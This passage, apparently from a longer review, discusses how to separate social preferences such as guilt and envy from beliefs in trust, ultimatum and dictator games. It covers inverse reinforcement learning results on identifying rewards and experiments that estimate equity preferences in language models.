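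The wrong assumption about beliefs had therefore distorted the estimated preferences. The better estimates also let the researchers distinguish people who made similar offers for different reasons. Among men without jobs, the model predicts mostly near-equal offers from two groups, the young and highly educated and the older and less educated. The young men make these offers mainly because they expect responders to reject lower ones, and the older men mainly because they dislike inequality.

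This is strong evidence that stated beliefs can help separate the two explanations, at least in a game played once. In a ten-round game, the observer would need to know the player's belief in every round, and asking repeatedly might change how people play. The observer could instead calculate beliefs from past moves, as the trust-game models do. But Bellemare and colleagues cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter on repeated two-player games, in which players' choices were more often best responses to their stated beliefs than to beliefs the analyst inferred from past decisions.

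### Controlling the belief

An experimenter can also measure a preference through choices whose outcome does not depend on the partner. Suppose the investor chooses between 20 for himself with nothing for the trustee, and x for each of them. He is indifferent when x = 20(1 − g), so if he is indifferent at x = 12, his guilt weight g is 0.4. If he is also indifferent between keeping and sending in the trust game, the log-odds equation gives q = 0.4. Researchers have also given language models choices of this kind.

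This approach works only if the guilt weight is the same in both games. The successful predictions for the dictator game suggest that preferences carry over to some extent. But Reuben and Suetens cite a 2011 study by Dreber and colleagues that found no correlation between cooperative strategies in repeated games and giving in a one-round dictator game. The repeated cooperation may have been mostly strategic, or people may weigh a partner's payoff differently when they have a history with that partner.

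With a scripted partner, the experimenter can set the belief instead of estimating it. The investor might learn that the trustee is a program that splits evenly in 30 per cent of rounds, and later that the figure is 70 per cent. The experimenter can then calculate λ from the change in his log-odds, and g from their level. Brooks and Szafir did something similar when they told people which strategy a virtual robot would follow. But a person may not mind being ahead of a program, which is a drawback for measuring equity. The study of 784 young investors avoided this by letting them believe that the computer trustee was a person, but the researchers then didn't know what each investor expected.

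Changing the payoffs can also help tell the two apart. *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) shows that researchers can test whether a player's beliefs are accurate by varying the other player's monetary payoffs while keeping the player's own the same. A player who cares only about their own money will respond to this change only if they expect it to affect what the other player does. A player who dislikes inequality also cares about the other player's payoff directly, so the experimenter has to choose more carefully which payoff to change.

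In the simplified trust game, the experimenter could pay the trustee 20 units whenever the investor keeps his money. Keeping it then leaves both players with 20, so guilt no longer gives the investor a reason to send. The payoffs after he sends are the same as before, so q should not change much. The log-odds become λ(30q − 20), which depend on the belief q but not on g. The three investors in the table, who all sent 73 per cent of the time at first, would now send 58, 16 and 0.3 per cent of the time. However, q may still change somewhat, because sending now means giving up an equal outcome and the investor may expect the trustee to respond differently to that.

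### When the preference itself depends on a belief

So far, a player's utility has depended only on what each player receives. Game theorists have also modelled guilt aversion, a dislike of disappointing the partner. This differs from the guilt weight g, because a guilt-averse trustee can be comfortable receiving much more than an investor who expected nothing from her.

Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2014), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, write the utility as

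U = own payoff − θ · max(payoff the partner expected − payoff the partner gets, 0)

Here θ is how much the player minds each unit of the partner's disappointment. The trustee in their game can either share, so that each player gets 2, or keep 4 and leave the investor with nothing. If the investor thought she would share with probability α, he expected 2α, so he is disappointed by that amount if she keeps the money. She cannot observe α, so she uses her estimate of it, β. Keeping is worth 4 − 2θβ to her and sharing is worth 2, so she shares if θβ is greater than 1.

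This creates a second trade-off between a preference and a belief. A trustee with θ = 2 and β = 0.6 behaves just like one with θ = 1.5 and β = 0.8. It also weakens the case for relying on the last round, because if the trustee is guilt-averse, an even split in round ten also reflects what she thinks the investor expects, and nine rounds of fair returns would have raised his expectations. Even a dictator game may not avoid the problem, since a person may give to avoid disappointing the recipient. *Guilt aversion and inequality in dictator games* (Battigalli, 2025) examines how guilt aversion and a taste for equity interact in that game.

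For years, the main evidence for guilt aversion was that trustees who thought the investor expected more also shared more. Charness and Dufwenberg reported this in 2006, and also found that cooperation rose when trustees could make promises. In 2008, Vanberg varied promises and expectations separately. The results suggested that people want to keep a promise because they made it, not just because the other person expects them to. Later studies have had mixed results.

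Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, took a different approach and changed the investor's payoffs. In one group both players had equal stakes, while in the other all of the investor's payoffs were doubled. These were the payoffs in euros, with the investor's first:

| Outcome | Equal stakes | Investor's stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Investor opts out | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Investor trusts, trustee shares | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
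| Investor trusts, trustee takes | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |

The trustee's own payoffs are the same in both groups, but the two motives predict opposite changes in sharing. With equal stakes, an inequity-averse trustee shares if g is at least 3/11, or about 0.27. With doubled stakes, sharing leaves her 8 behind, so g has to be at least (3 + 8e)/11, where e is her envy weight. If e is 0.25, this threshold is about 0.45. Inequity aversion therefore predicts less sharing when the stakes are doubled.

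With doubled stakes, a guilt-averse trustee who takes the money causes up to twice as much disappointment. She shares if θβ is at least 0.375 with equal stakes, or at least half that with doubled stakes. An investor who cares only about his own money trusts her only if he thinks she is at least 50 per cent likely to share, so if she understands this, β is between 0.5 and 1. A trustee in this range who shares with equal stakes would therefore also share with doubled stakes, even if β fell from 1 to 0.5. This let Stringhi predict that guilt aversion would produce at least as much sharing with doubled stakes as with equal stakes, without knowing what each trustee believed.

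The experiment involved 128 people at Bocconi University, who each played eight rounds with a different partner every time. Trustees decided whether to share without knowing whether the investor had trusted them. Investors estimated how many trustees would share, and trustees guessed their partner's estimate:

| Measure | Equal stakes | Investor's stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who trusted | 34.4% | 14.1% |
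| Trustees who shared | 44.1% | 20.3% |
| Investors' average estimate of sharing | 30% | 20% |
| Trustees' average guess of that estimate | 35% | 20% |

Sharing fell by more than half, as inequity aversion predicts. A wish to maximise the players' total earnings cannot explain the fall, because sharing produced 24 euros in total with doubled stakes and only 16 with equal stakes.

The test of guilt aversion is less decisive than the opposite predictions suggest, because the trustees' reported beliefs were well below the 50 per cent that the theory assumes. Based on their average guesses, the disappointment they expected to cause by taking the money rose only from about 2.8 to 3.2 euros, so guilt aversion would predict at most a small increase in sharing. A large fall is still inconsistent with that prediction, but modest guilt aversion could have been present and outweighed by envy. Trustees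 who thought the investor expected more shared more often, with a correlation of 0.45. Guilt aversion predicts this link, but the link would also appear if people who share assume that others expect sharing.

Individual behaviour also varied more than the averages suggest. According to a table of behavioural traits in the published paper, 9 of the 64 trustees acted in line with inequity aversion, 1 acted in line with guilt aversion, and 25 always took the money. The fall in sharing is evidence about envy more than about g, because the change was in how far behind a trustee would be if she shared. A model without envy would predict no change in how often these trustees share.

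## What if the agent does not plan as the model assumes?

Even when an observer knows exactly how an investor chooses, different combinations of guilt weight and belief about the trustee can explain the same choices. When the investor is a trained network, the observer also does not know how it chooses. The players in Hula and colleagues' model look a fixed number of rounds ahead, put a value on each option and choose by softmax. A network may do something similar, or it may have learned a rule that resembles planning only in some situations.

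Take a trustee who always returns half of what she receives. She may have a guilt weight of 1 and plan as the model assumes. She may have g = 0 and share only to coax the investor. Or returning half may be a fixed habit that has nothing to do with anyone's payoff. These explanations predict the following returns:

| Situation | Guilty planner | Selfish coaxer | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round three, investor sends 20 | Half | Half, if she looks far enough ahead | Half |
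| Round ten, investor sends 20 | Half | Nothing | Half |
| Round ten, investor sends 10 | A third | Nothing | Half |
| Round ten, investor sends 20, experimenter doubles what she returns | A third | Nothing | Half |

In the last two rows, returning a third leaves the players with equal amounts. In the fourth row, for example, returning 20 leaves both with 40.

If she returns half in all four situations, habit looks like the best explanation. But guilt or selfishness can also explain her choices if the observer adds a suitable mistake to her planning and leaves her preferences unchanged. She may feel guilt but consider only how she divides the money in front of her, overlooking both what the investor kept and the doubling. Or she may be selfish but never believe that the game is about to end.

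### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such a repair always exists. They split an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

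More data cannot help, because the proof already gives the observer the complete policy. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because each is just the policy plus a few lines of code:

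- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the best immediate action, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the worst immediate action, with the negative of that reward

For the trustee, the first pair is the fixed habit. In the second, she likes returning half for its own sake, and in the third, she hates it and always does what she hates most. Simplicity also fails to separate the true pair from its mirror image, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, because adding two minus signs makes a program barely longer.

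Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue it must contain detailed information about the agent's biases that the policy alone does not determine. This is plausible for people, but for a network that learned by imitation, "returns half, whatever the payoffs" could be the correct description.

Even if all these explanations predict the same behaviour now, it matters which is true once something changes the planner. Suppose a software update teaches the trustee to recognise the last round. If she was a selfish coaxer, she will start keeping the money, and if she was guilty, she won't. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for predicting, which applies here only while the planner stays the same.

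### What modest assumptions restore

An observer can start by assuming that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks and is reasonably good at getting what it wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested these assumptions on simulated agents with known rewards. The agents moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that chose its actions by softmax.

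A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the program then worked backwards to the rewards. To score it, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| What the program started from | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Some tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| A near-optimal planner, adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86.4% |
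| A fixed assumption that the agent chooses by softmax | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| No assumption that the agent plans well, and no known rewards | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since nothing stopped the program from settling on a bad planner with the wrong reward. Adding one weak assumption raised the score from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. However, when the researchers replaced the flexible network with an exact model of optimal planning, the score for a perfectly optimal agent rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. The exact model scored only 8.7 per cent for an optimal planner that chose by softmax.

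The assumption that an agent is good at getting what it wants is harder to apply to the trust game than to a grid, where an agent that walks into penalties is clearly doing badly. A trustee who gives money away is doing badly only if she is selfish, and the observer is trying to find out whether she is selfish. Tasks with known rewards are more promising, and a developer can create them by training an agent towards a chosen preference.

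### Inferring biases along with preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) specify several ways an agent may go wrong and infer these together with its preferences. Each agent they consider has a utility for every outcome, a starting belief about the world, a choice precision and a way of discounting the future. Some of these agents do not discount, and the rest discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a hyperbolic agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to it now, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

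A naive agent does not foresee that its preferences will reverse like this, while a sophisticated one does and avoids temptation. In one example, an agent heading for a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and goes in. A standard model could explain the detour only as noise, but the richer model can infer that the agent prefers the cafe overall and is naive about temptation. Over three episodes, the agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once, and the richer model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe.

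The same calculation handles false beliefs. If the agent walks past a closed noodle shop before reaching the cafe, it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the posterior, the more firmly the agent believed the shop was open, the more it must have liked noodles.

Evans and colleagues get these results by assuming that every agent chooses by softmax, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has no biases other than those they list. They also use uniform priors within chosen limits, and the 0.59 rises if they give very noisy choice a lower prior probability. They checked the model against other people's judgments rather than known preferences. In the three-episode case, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to confirm much.

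Adding a bias to the list also weakens evidence that looked strong without it. Suppose the trustee splits 60 units evenly in round ten. At the usual precision, this favours g = 1 over g = 0 by more than 20,000 to 1. If the observer allows a 10 per cent chance that she wrongly expects more rounds, and assumes that a selfish trustee with this belief splits evenly 80 per cent of the time, the odds fall to about 12 to 1. For a language model that has lost count of the rounds, 10 per cent may be too low.

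### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much error the missing ones cause. Most of the theory on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that an observer who assumes softmax choice will find a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the real agent takes every action with some probability and its best actions most often. This holds with unlimited data and a correct model of the environment. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal choice has no such guarantee if the agent deviates from that assumption at all.

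An observer who assumes the wrong λ can identify an agent's best action and still misestimate her guilt weight. Suppose a trustee with g = 0.4 and λ = 1/3 holds 60 units in the last round and can return at most half. Each extra 10 units she returns lowers the log-probability of her choice by 10λ(1 − 2g), or 0.67. From this, an observer who assumes λ = 1 will infer g = 0.47, and one who assumes λ = 1/6 will infer g = 0.3. Both correctly conclude that keeping everything is her best choice.

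In the general theory, assuming the wrong choice precision λ is harmless, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact in a broader theorem, which shows that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the agent itself does if softmax choice with some nearby reward explains the agent's behaviour. The trust-game model does not allow rewards to be rescaled, because it fixes the value of one unit of a player's own money at 1. The theorem also excludes agents that never vary their choices, such as a trustee who always returns half.

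Errors about the future can do more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. It shows that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, where the two have little to do with each other. The same holds for any error about how actions lead to new states.

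The reason is a transformation called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the agent's discount rate. These additions cancel out over time, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the observer's γ is off by 0.001, they no longer cancel, and 0.001 × Φ(next state) is left over at each step. This leftover can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong model of the environment can also prevent the observer from finding the right optimal policies, which is a less ambitious aim.

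Skalse and Abate prove these results for the set of all possible rewards, and they note that a narrower set may avoid them. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function defines a very narrow set that doesn't allow an arbitrary Φ, so a small error in what we assume about the agent usually causes only a limited error in the estimate. In the one-round investor example, misjudging his belief q by 0.1 shifts the estimate of g by 0.15. But this relies on the assumption that the agent's real objective belongs to this set, which is a strong assumption for a network whose training may have rewarded something other than payoffs, such as agreeable replies.

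Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger conditions. They first show that when actions are continuous, an agent can behave almost exactly as the observer's model predicts and still mislead the observer badly about the reward. They construct such an agent by altering its behaviour only at the exact actions in the observer's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

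Their main theorem bounds the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities

It requires that enough data would single out one reward, and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward's parameters change. In the last round, a softmax trustee meets the second condition after a full investment but not after an investment of 5, because every guilt weight then predicts the same choice and c is zero. The condition may also fail in earlier rounds, because g also affects how she plans.

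Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence itself for agents with a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the environment. With five actions and discount rates near 0.9, the bound is about 1,000 times the error times the largest possible reward, so it is only informative when the error is tiny. Their experiments are more encouraging. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the observer's model moved from near-optimal play towards that policy, its estimate of where the pilot wanted to land steadily improved. However, the last model in the series was exact by construction, and an observer of a new agent can't count on having an exact model.

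The kind of error matters as well as its size. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), short-sightedness hurt the inference much more when the observer assumed a far-sighted softmax planner than when the observer knew the agent was short-sighted. An agent that sees only four steps ahead may ignore a large reward beyond that range, and an observer who assumes the agent is far-sighted would conclude that it doesn't want the reward.

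*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case in which none of the rewards the observer considers fits exactly. It shows that the error in the predicted behaviour is at most about twice the misfit of the best available model, plus terms that shrink with more data. The bound does not apply to the inferred reward, which can be wrong even when the predictions are good.

### When the environment is another player

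In a game, part of the environment is the partner. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask how many different partners an observer needs to see an agent play against. If the game has M states and the partner's action can affect the agent's payoff in K independent ways, the minimum number of distinct partner policies is

(MK − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up

With two states and K = 2, the answer is three. Observing the agent under different rules for how the game changes state cannot make up for a missing partner.

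The partners must also differ enough in their behaviour. Three partners who cooperate 50.0, 50.1 and 50.2 per cent of the time satisfy the formula, but the observer learns almost nothing from them. When the agent faces one partner at a time, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data if the partners' policies are ten times more alike. Liu and Lin illustrate this with American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly. Its rival Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the cases, so the data provide little evidence of how American would value a route without Southwest. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest had an uncertainty range about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

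The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's discount rate and the distribution of its noise, that payoffs stay the same across partners, and that play depends only on the current public state. It also assumes equilibrium, so the agent must already know how the partner behaves, which an investor still learning about the trustee does not. Fehr and Schmidt's function has far fewer unknowns than Liu and Lin's payoffs, so estimating it requires fewer partners, but nearly identical partners would still add little information.

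Other multi-agent results address different sources of error. *DIML* (2026) notes that many rewards can explain the same equilibrium, and that earlier work identified a unique reward by assuming a form of noisy choice similar to softmax. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when an observer estimates the players' policies and the environment from limited data, every reward that fits the true game is close to one that fits the estimated game. This limits the error caused by too few observations, but it does not help an observer who is wrong about how the agents choose or who has to pick one reward from the many that fit.

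### Checks an observer can run

An observer can first test whether the planning model explains the choices better than a simple habit, and a single modest investment can be more informative for this than ten generous ones. Suppose a habitual trustee returns half 90 per cent of the time and chooses each of the other four options 2.5 per cent of the time, while a guilty planner has g = 1, λ = 1/3 and no interest in later rounds. If the investor sends 20 ten times and the trustee returns half each time, the evidence favours the guilty planner by only 1.4 to 1. If he sends 10 and she still returns half, that one choice favours the habit by about 7 to 1, and three such choices favour it by about 330 to 1.

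The habit needs to be a plausible alternative to planning, unlike the learner in Xiang and colleagues' comparison. Better alternatives would be repeating the previous return or matching the partner's last move.

Simulating new games from the fitted model can reveal failures that an overall score does not show, as it did for Hula and colleagues' first model. A guilty planner fitted to the trustee who always returns half would return a third in 69 per cent of simulated rounds after an investment of 10.

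The observer can also test the model formally before inferring any preferences. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) describes such a test for groups of agents that may be coordinating efficiently. It checks whether any set of utilities could explain the group's noisy choices. The test keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit, but this does not guarantee that it will detect a wrong model.

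The hardest test of prediction is to fit the agent in one setting, freeze the estimates and predict its play in another. The observer could fit ten-round games with a cooperative partner, then predict games with one round, doubled returns or a partner who returns nothing. A model that fails has the wrong preference, the wrong planner or both. A model that succeeds may still have the wrong preference. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls in their grids but kept the rewards, the program that had recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward was the best at predicting an optimal agent's moves, with 72 per cent accuracy. The version that began with a near-optimal planner reached 64 per cent.

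A more direct check is to give an agent a known preference and see whether the observer can infer it. Shah and colleagues did this with preferences over squares on a grid, without giving the program each agent's bias. Their agents had no partners and planned with variants of a standard algorithm. An equivalent test for the trust game would train networks by reinforcement learning to maximise Fehr and Schmidt's utility with a chosen g, then give the observer only the records of their games. Unlike parameter recovery, this would let each network develop its own way of choosing. The tester would first have to confirm that training had worked, because a network trained with g = 1 may only have learned to return half.

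Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the agent could also separate explanations that fit the same choice. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. An observer who read her algorithm could see whether it calls when the cards give her more than an even chance of winning or when Bob's behaviour gives her less than an even chance, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A trained network's internal quantities have no such names, so the observer would first have to find out which of them, if any, represents the partner's payoff.

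## Do language models choose as if they had stable equity preferences?

The last step of a language model's choices follows a known rule, although an observer does not know how the model reaches an answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampling program picks one with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the pick is. This is the softmax rule of the trust-game models, with the network's scores in place of values.

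Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that when a model has to answer with a single token, sampling that token is exactly a random utility choice. The chooser in a random utility model adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Economists have used such models since the 1970s to estimate preferences from people's choices, but they have to assume how the shocks are distributed. For a language model, the sampling program fixes that distribution. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can also read the model's scores for the options directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

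If the scores rise by κ for each unit of value, the choice precision λ is κ/T, where T is the temperature. A user can therefore double λ by halving T without changing the model's preferences.

The proof holds for any scores, including those of a model that always answers A. Such a model is a random utility chooser whose utility depends on the option's letter. A fitted weight is meaningful only if the scores depend on the payoffs, which has to be tested by experiment.

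### Stable rankings, unstable odds

Buchanan and Foster measured attitudes to risk, not equity. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and in risk, which the prompt gave as a standard deviation. Seven had public weights, including Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1, and five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt stopped just before the answer, so the models replied with one letter and could not reason first.

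The models ranked the portfolios consistently. Whenever one portfolio offered a higher return with less risk, every model gave it the higher probability. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare. Eleven of the twelve models avoided them in at least 95 per cent of the cases tested, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86 per cent. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. For a portfolio with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the fitted formula gives a value of 6.9 for Qwen 3 (8B) and −1.4 for Ministral 3.

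The strength of a model's preference between two options was much less stable. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should leave the odds between those two unchanged, but Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a 15-fold change.

The order of the options mattered most when they were close in value. In the seven models with public weights, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of choices between portfolios of about equal value. This makes g harder to measure, because the most informative choices are the close ones. A trustee with g near 0.5 is nearly indifferent between keeping 60 units and splitting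 them, so the order in which the prompt lists her options could decide her choice. Researchers can cancel much of this bias by presenting every choice in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did.

Small changes in wording also changed the estimates. When the prompt listed the same portfolios in a compact table instead of in sentences, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 (8B) was one-sixtieth as large. Gemma 4's estimate barely changed across three wordings.

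Buchanan and Foster also let four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before answering. The position bias grew in all four. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40 per cent in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. When a model reasons first, its final letter comes from a softmax over scores that depend on the reasoning it has just written. That reasoning differs from run to run, so the choices over many runs may not fit any single combination of preference and precision.

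Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), training it further on examples to give it a chosen attitude to risk. Before this training, they estimated its risk weight at 0.0091. They aimed for weights of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and on new portfolios they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. So an observer can recover a preference that someone deliberately installed in a language model. However, the training pushed the model's scores directly towards the formula they later fitted, so this result does not show how well the method works on a model that has developed its own way of choosing.

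### Envy and guilt in the ultimatum game

Researchers first estimated equity preferences in language models with the ultimatum game. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to several models and found higher guilt weights and lower envy weights than in people. One model, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer, which would give it a very large envy weight, but envy cannot explain rejecting an even split.

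Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran the game with Gemma-7B, a small model from Google. It played both roles with sums from 2 to 10 units, 100 times in each setting. The researchers set their estimates beside typical human values:

| Weight | Gemma-7B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (e) | 0.454 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Guilt (g) | 0.542 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

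They calculated the envy weight e from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time. They also report that Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, which is hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.454. A responder with that weight would refuse 1 or 2 units out of 10, because her dislike of being so far behind would outweigh the value of the money. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires an envy weight of at most 0.125. The conclusion that Gemma shows less envy than people still holds, but the value of 0.454 is doubtful.

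A more serious problem with the guilt estimate is that Corazzini and colleagues calculated g from the average offer, and a proposer may offer a lot because it expects lower offers to be rejected. A proposer with no guilt at all will offer half of 10 units if it thinks that an offer of 4 has less than a five-in-six chance of acceptance, an offer of 3 less than a five-in-seven chance, and so on for lower offers. Gemma's own choices as a responder suggest that a partner like itself would have accepted much less. But there is no evidence that Gemma expected such a partner when it made offers, and descriptions of people refusing low offers are common in the kind of text that language models learn from. An experimenter could ask the model how likely it thought each offer was to be accepted, as Bellemare and colleagues asked people.

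Even if the risk of rejection did not affect the offers, every guilt weight above 0.5 would make an even split the best offer, so the offers could not show which of these weights a model has.

### Games without a veto

A split in a dictator game is better evidence of an equity preference than an offer in an ultimatum game, because the recipient cannot refuse it and so fear of rejection does not affect the choice. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used games of this kind and found that most models favoured equal splits. Their estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's weights indicate a stronger dislike of inequality than most experiments with people have found.

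But the preference was easy to shift. When Cook and colleagues reworded the task to hide its social context, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. The rewording was meant to leave the payoffs unchanged, and in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, utility depends only on how much each player gets. The estimates therefore partly capture how a model reacts to a description of sharing with someone.

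A guilt or envy weight also implies that a large gap matters more than a small one. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested this with four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, that could pay to punish a player for dividing 30 units unfairly with someone else. The models punished more often than people did, and the cost deterred them less. People punished more as the division became less equal. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10, although the gap grew from 2 units to 10. This looks more like a rule against any unequal split than a weight on the size of the gap. It also makes the low envy estimates from the ultimatum game harder to interpret, because models that accept poor offers for themselves may still punish slight unfairness towards others.

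Motives that a formula leaves out can also inflate g. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adds a weight for "Kantian morality", the payoff the agent would get if both players chose the same strategy, and estimates it for GPT-4o together with guilt and choice noise. A player with a high Kantian weight may share even if it does not mind being ahead, and an observer who fitted only e and g would attribute the sharing to guilt.

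### Selfish and unselfish personas

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single line of instruction can affect a chatbot's choices. Between November 2023 and January 2024, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) played one-round and six-round trust games in which both players started each round with 12 points. The chatbots played with no particular persona, as a selfish player or as an unselfish one.

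Without a persona, all three models sent about half of their points in the one-round game, much as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23 and 32 per cent of what they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. Equal payoffs would have required returning between a third and a half, depending on how much the sender had sent, so the receiver usually still ended up ahead.

Changing the persona affected the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did. In the one-round game, Claude sent 87 per cent when told to be unselfish and 20 per cent when told to be selfish. As a receiver, the selfish Claude returned nothing. Play was inconsistent even with the same persona. The selfish Claude sent 66 per cent at the start of the six-round game, but 18 per cent in a version that could end early.

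The chatbots also responded erratically to their partner's behavior. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next investment by about 14 points. Claude with no persona lowered its investment by about 2 points, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly changed theirs.

These responses provide little evidence of how the models learn about a partner, because each chatbot played both sides, so the partner's type was not hidden from the sender. Each chatbot produced five six-round games, or 30 one-round games, in response to a single request. The models have long been superseded, and the experiment is now useful mainly for showing the size of the persona effect.

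### Twenty-five models in the same games

Different models given the same prompt can cooperate at very different rates, which suggests that g is not mainly a product of the prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of pure coordination or competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

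Those two models faced different partners. The 16 mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once in each condition. It is fairer to compare GPT-5 Nano with Gemini 3 Flash, because both were in the larger group. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time, so the difference between models is still very large.

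Cooperation also changed between versions from the same developer. It fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. An upgraded agent may therefore treat its partners differently than before.

A cooperation rate is not a guilt weight, but the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives some information about g. In one of Affonso's versions, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. With no more rounds to come, a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate does better by cooperating only if g is at least 0.4. A player with g = 0.6 also has to think that the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and envy would raise that figure. Three models illustrate how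 differently the game can end:

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A selfish player coaxing its partner would do the same, but a player with a high guilt weight might also defect if it expected its partner to defect.

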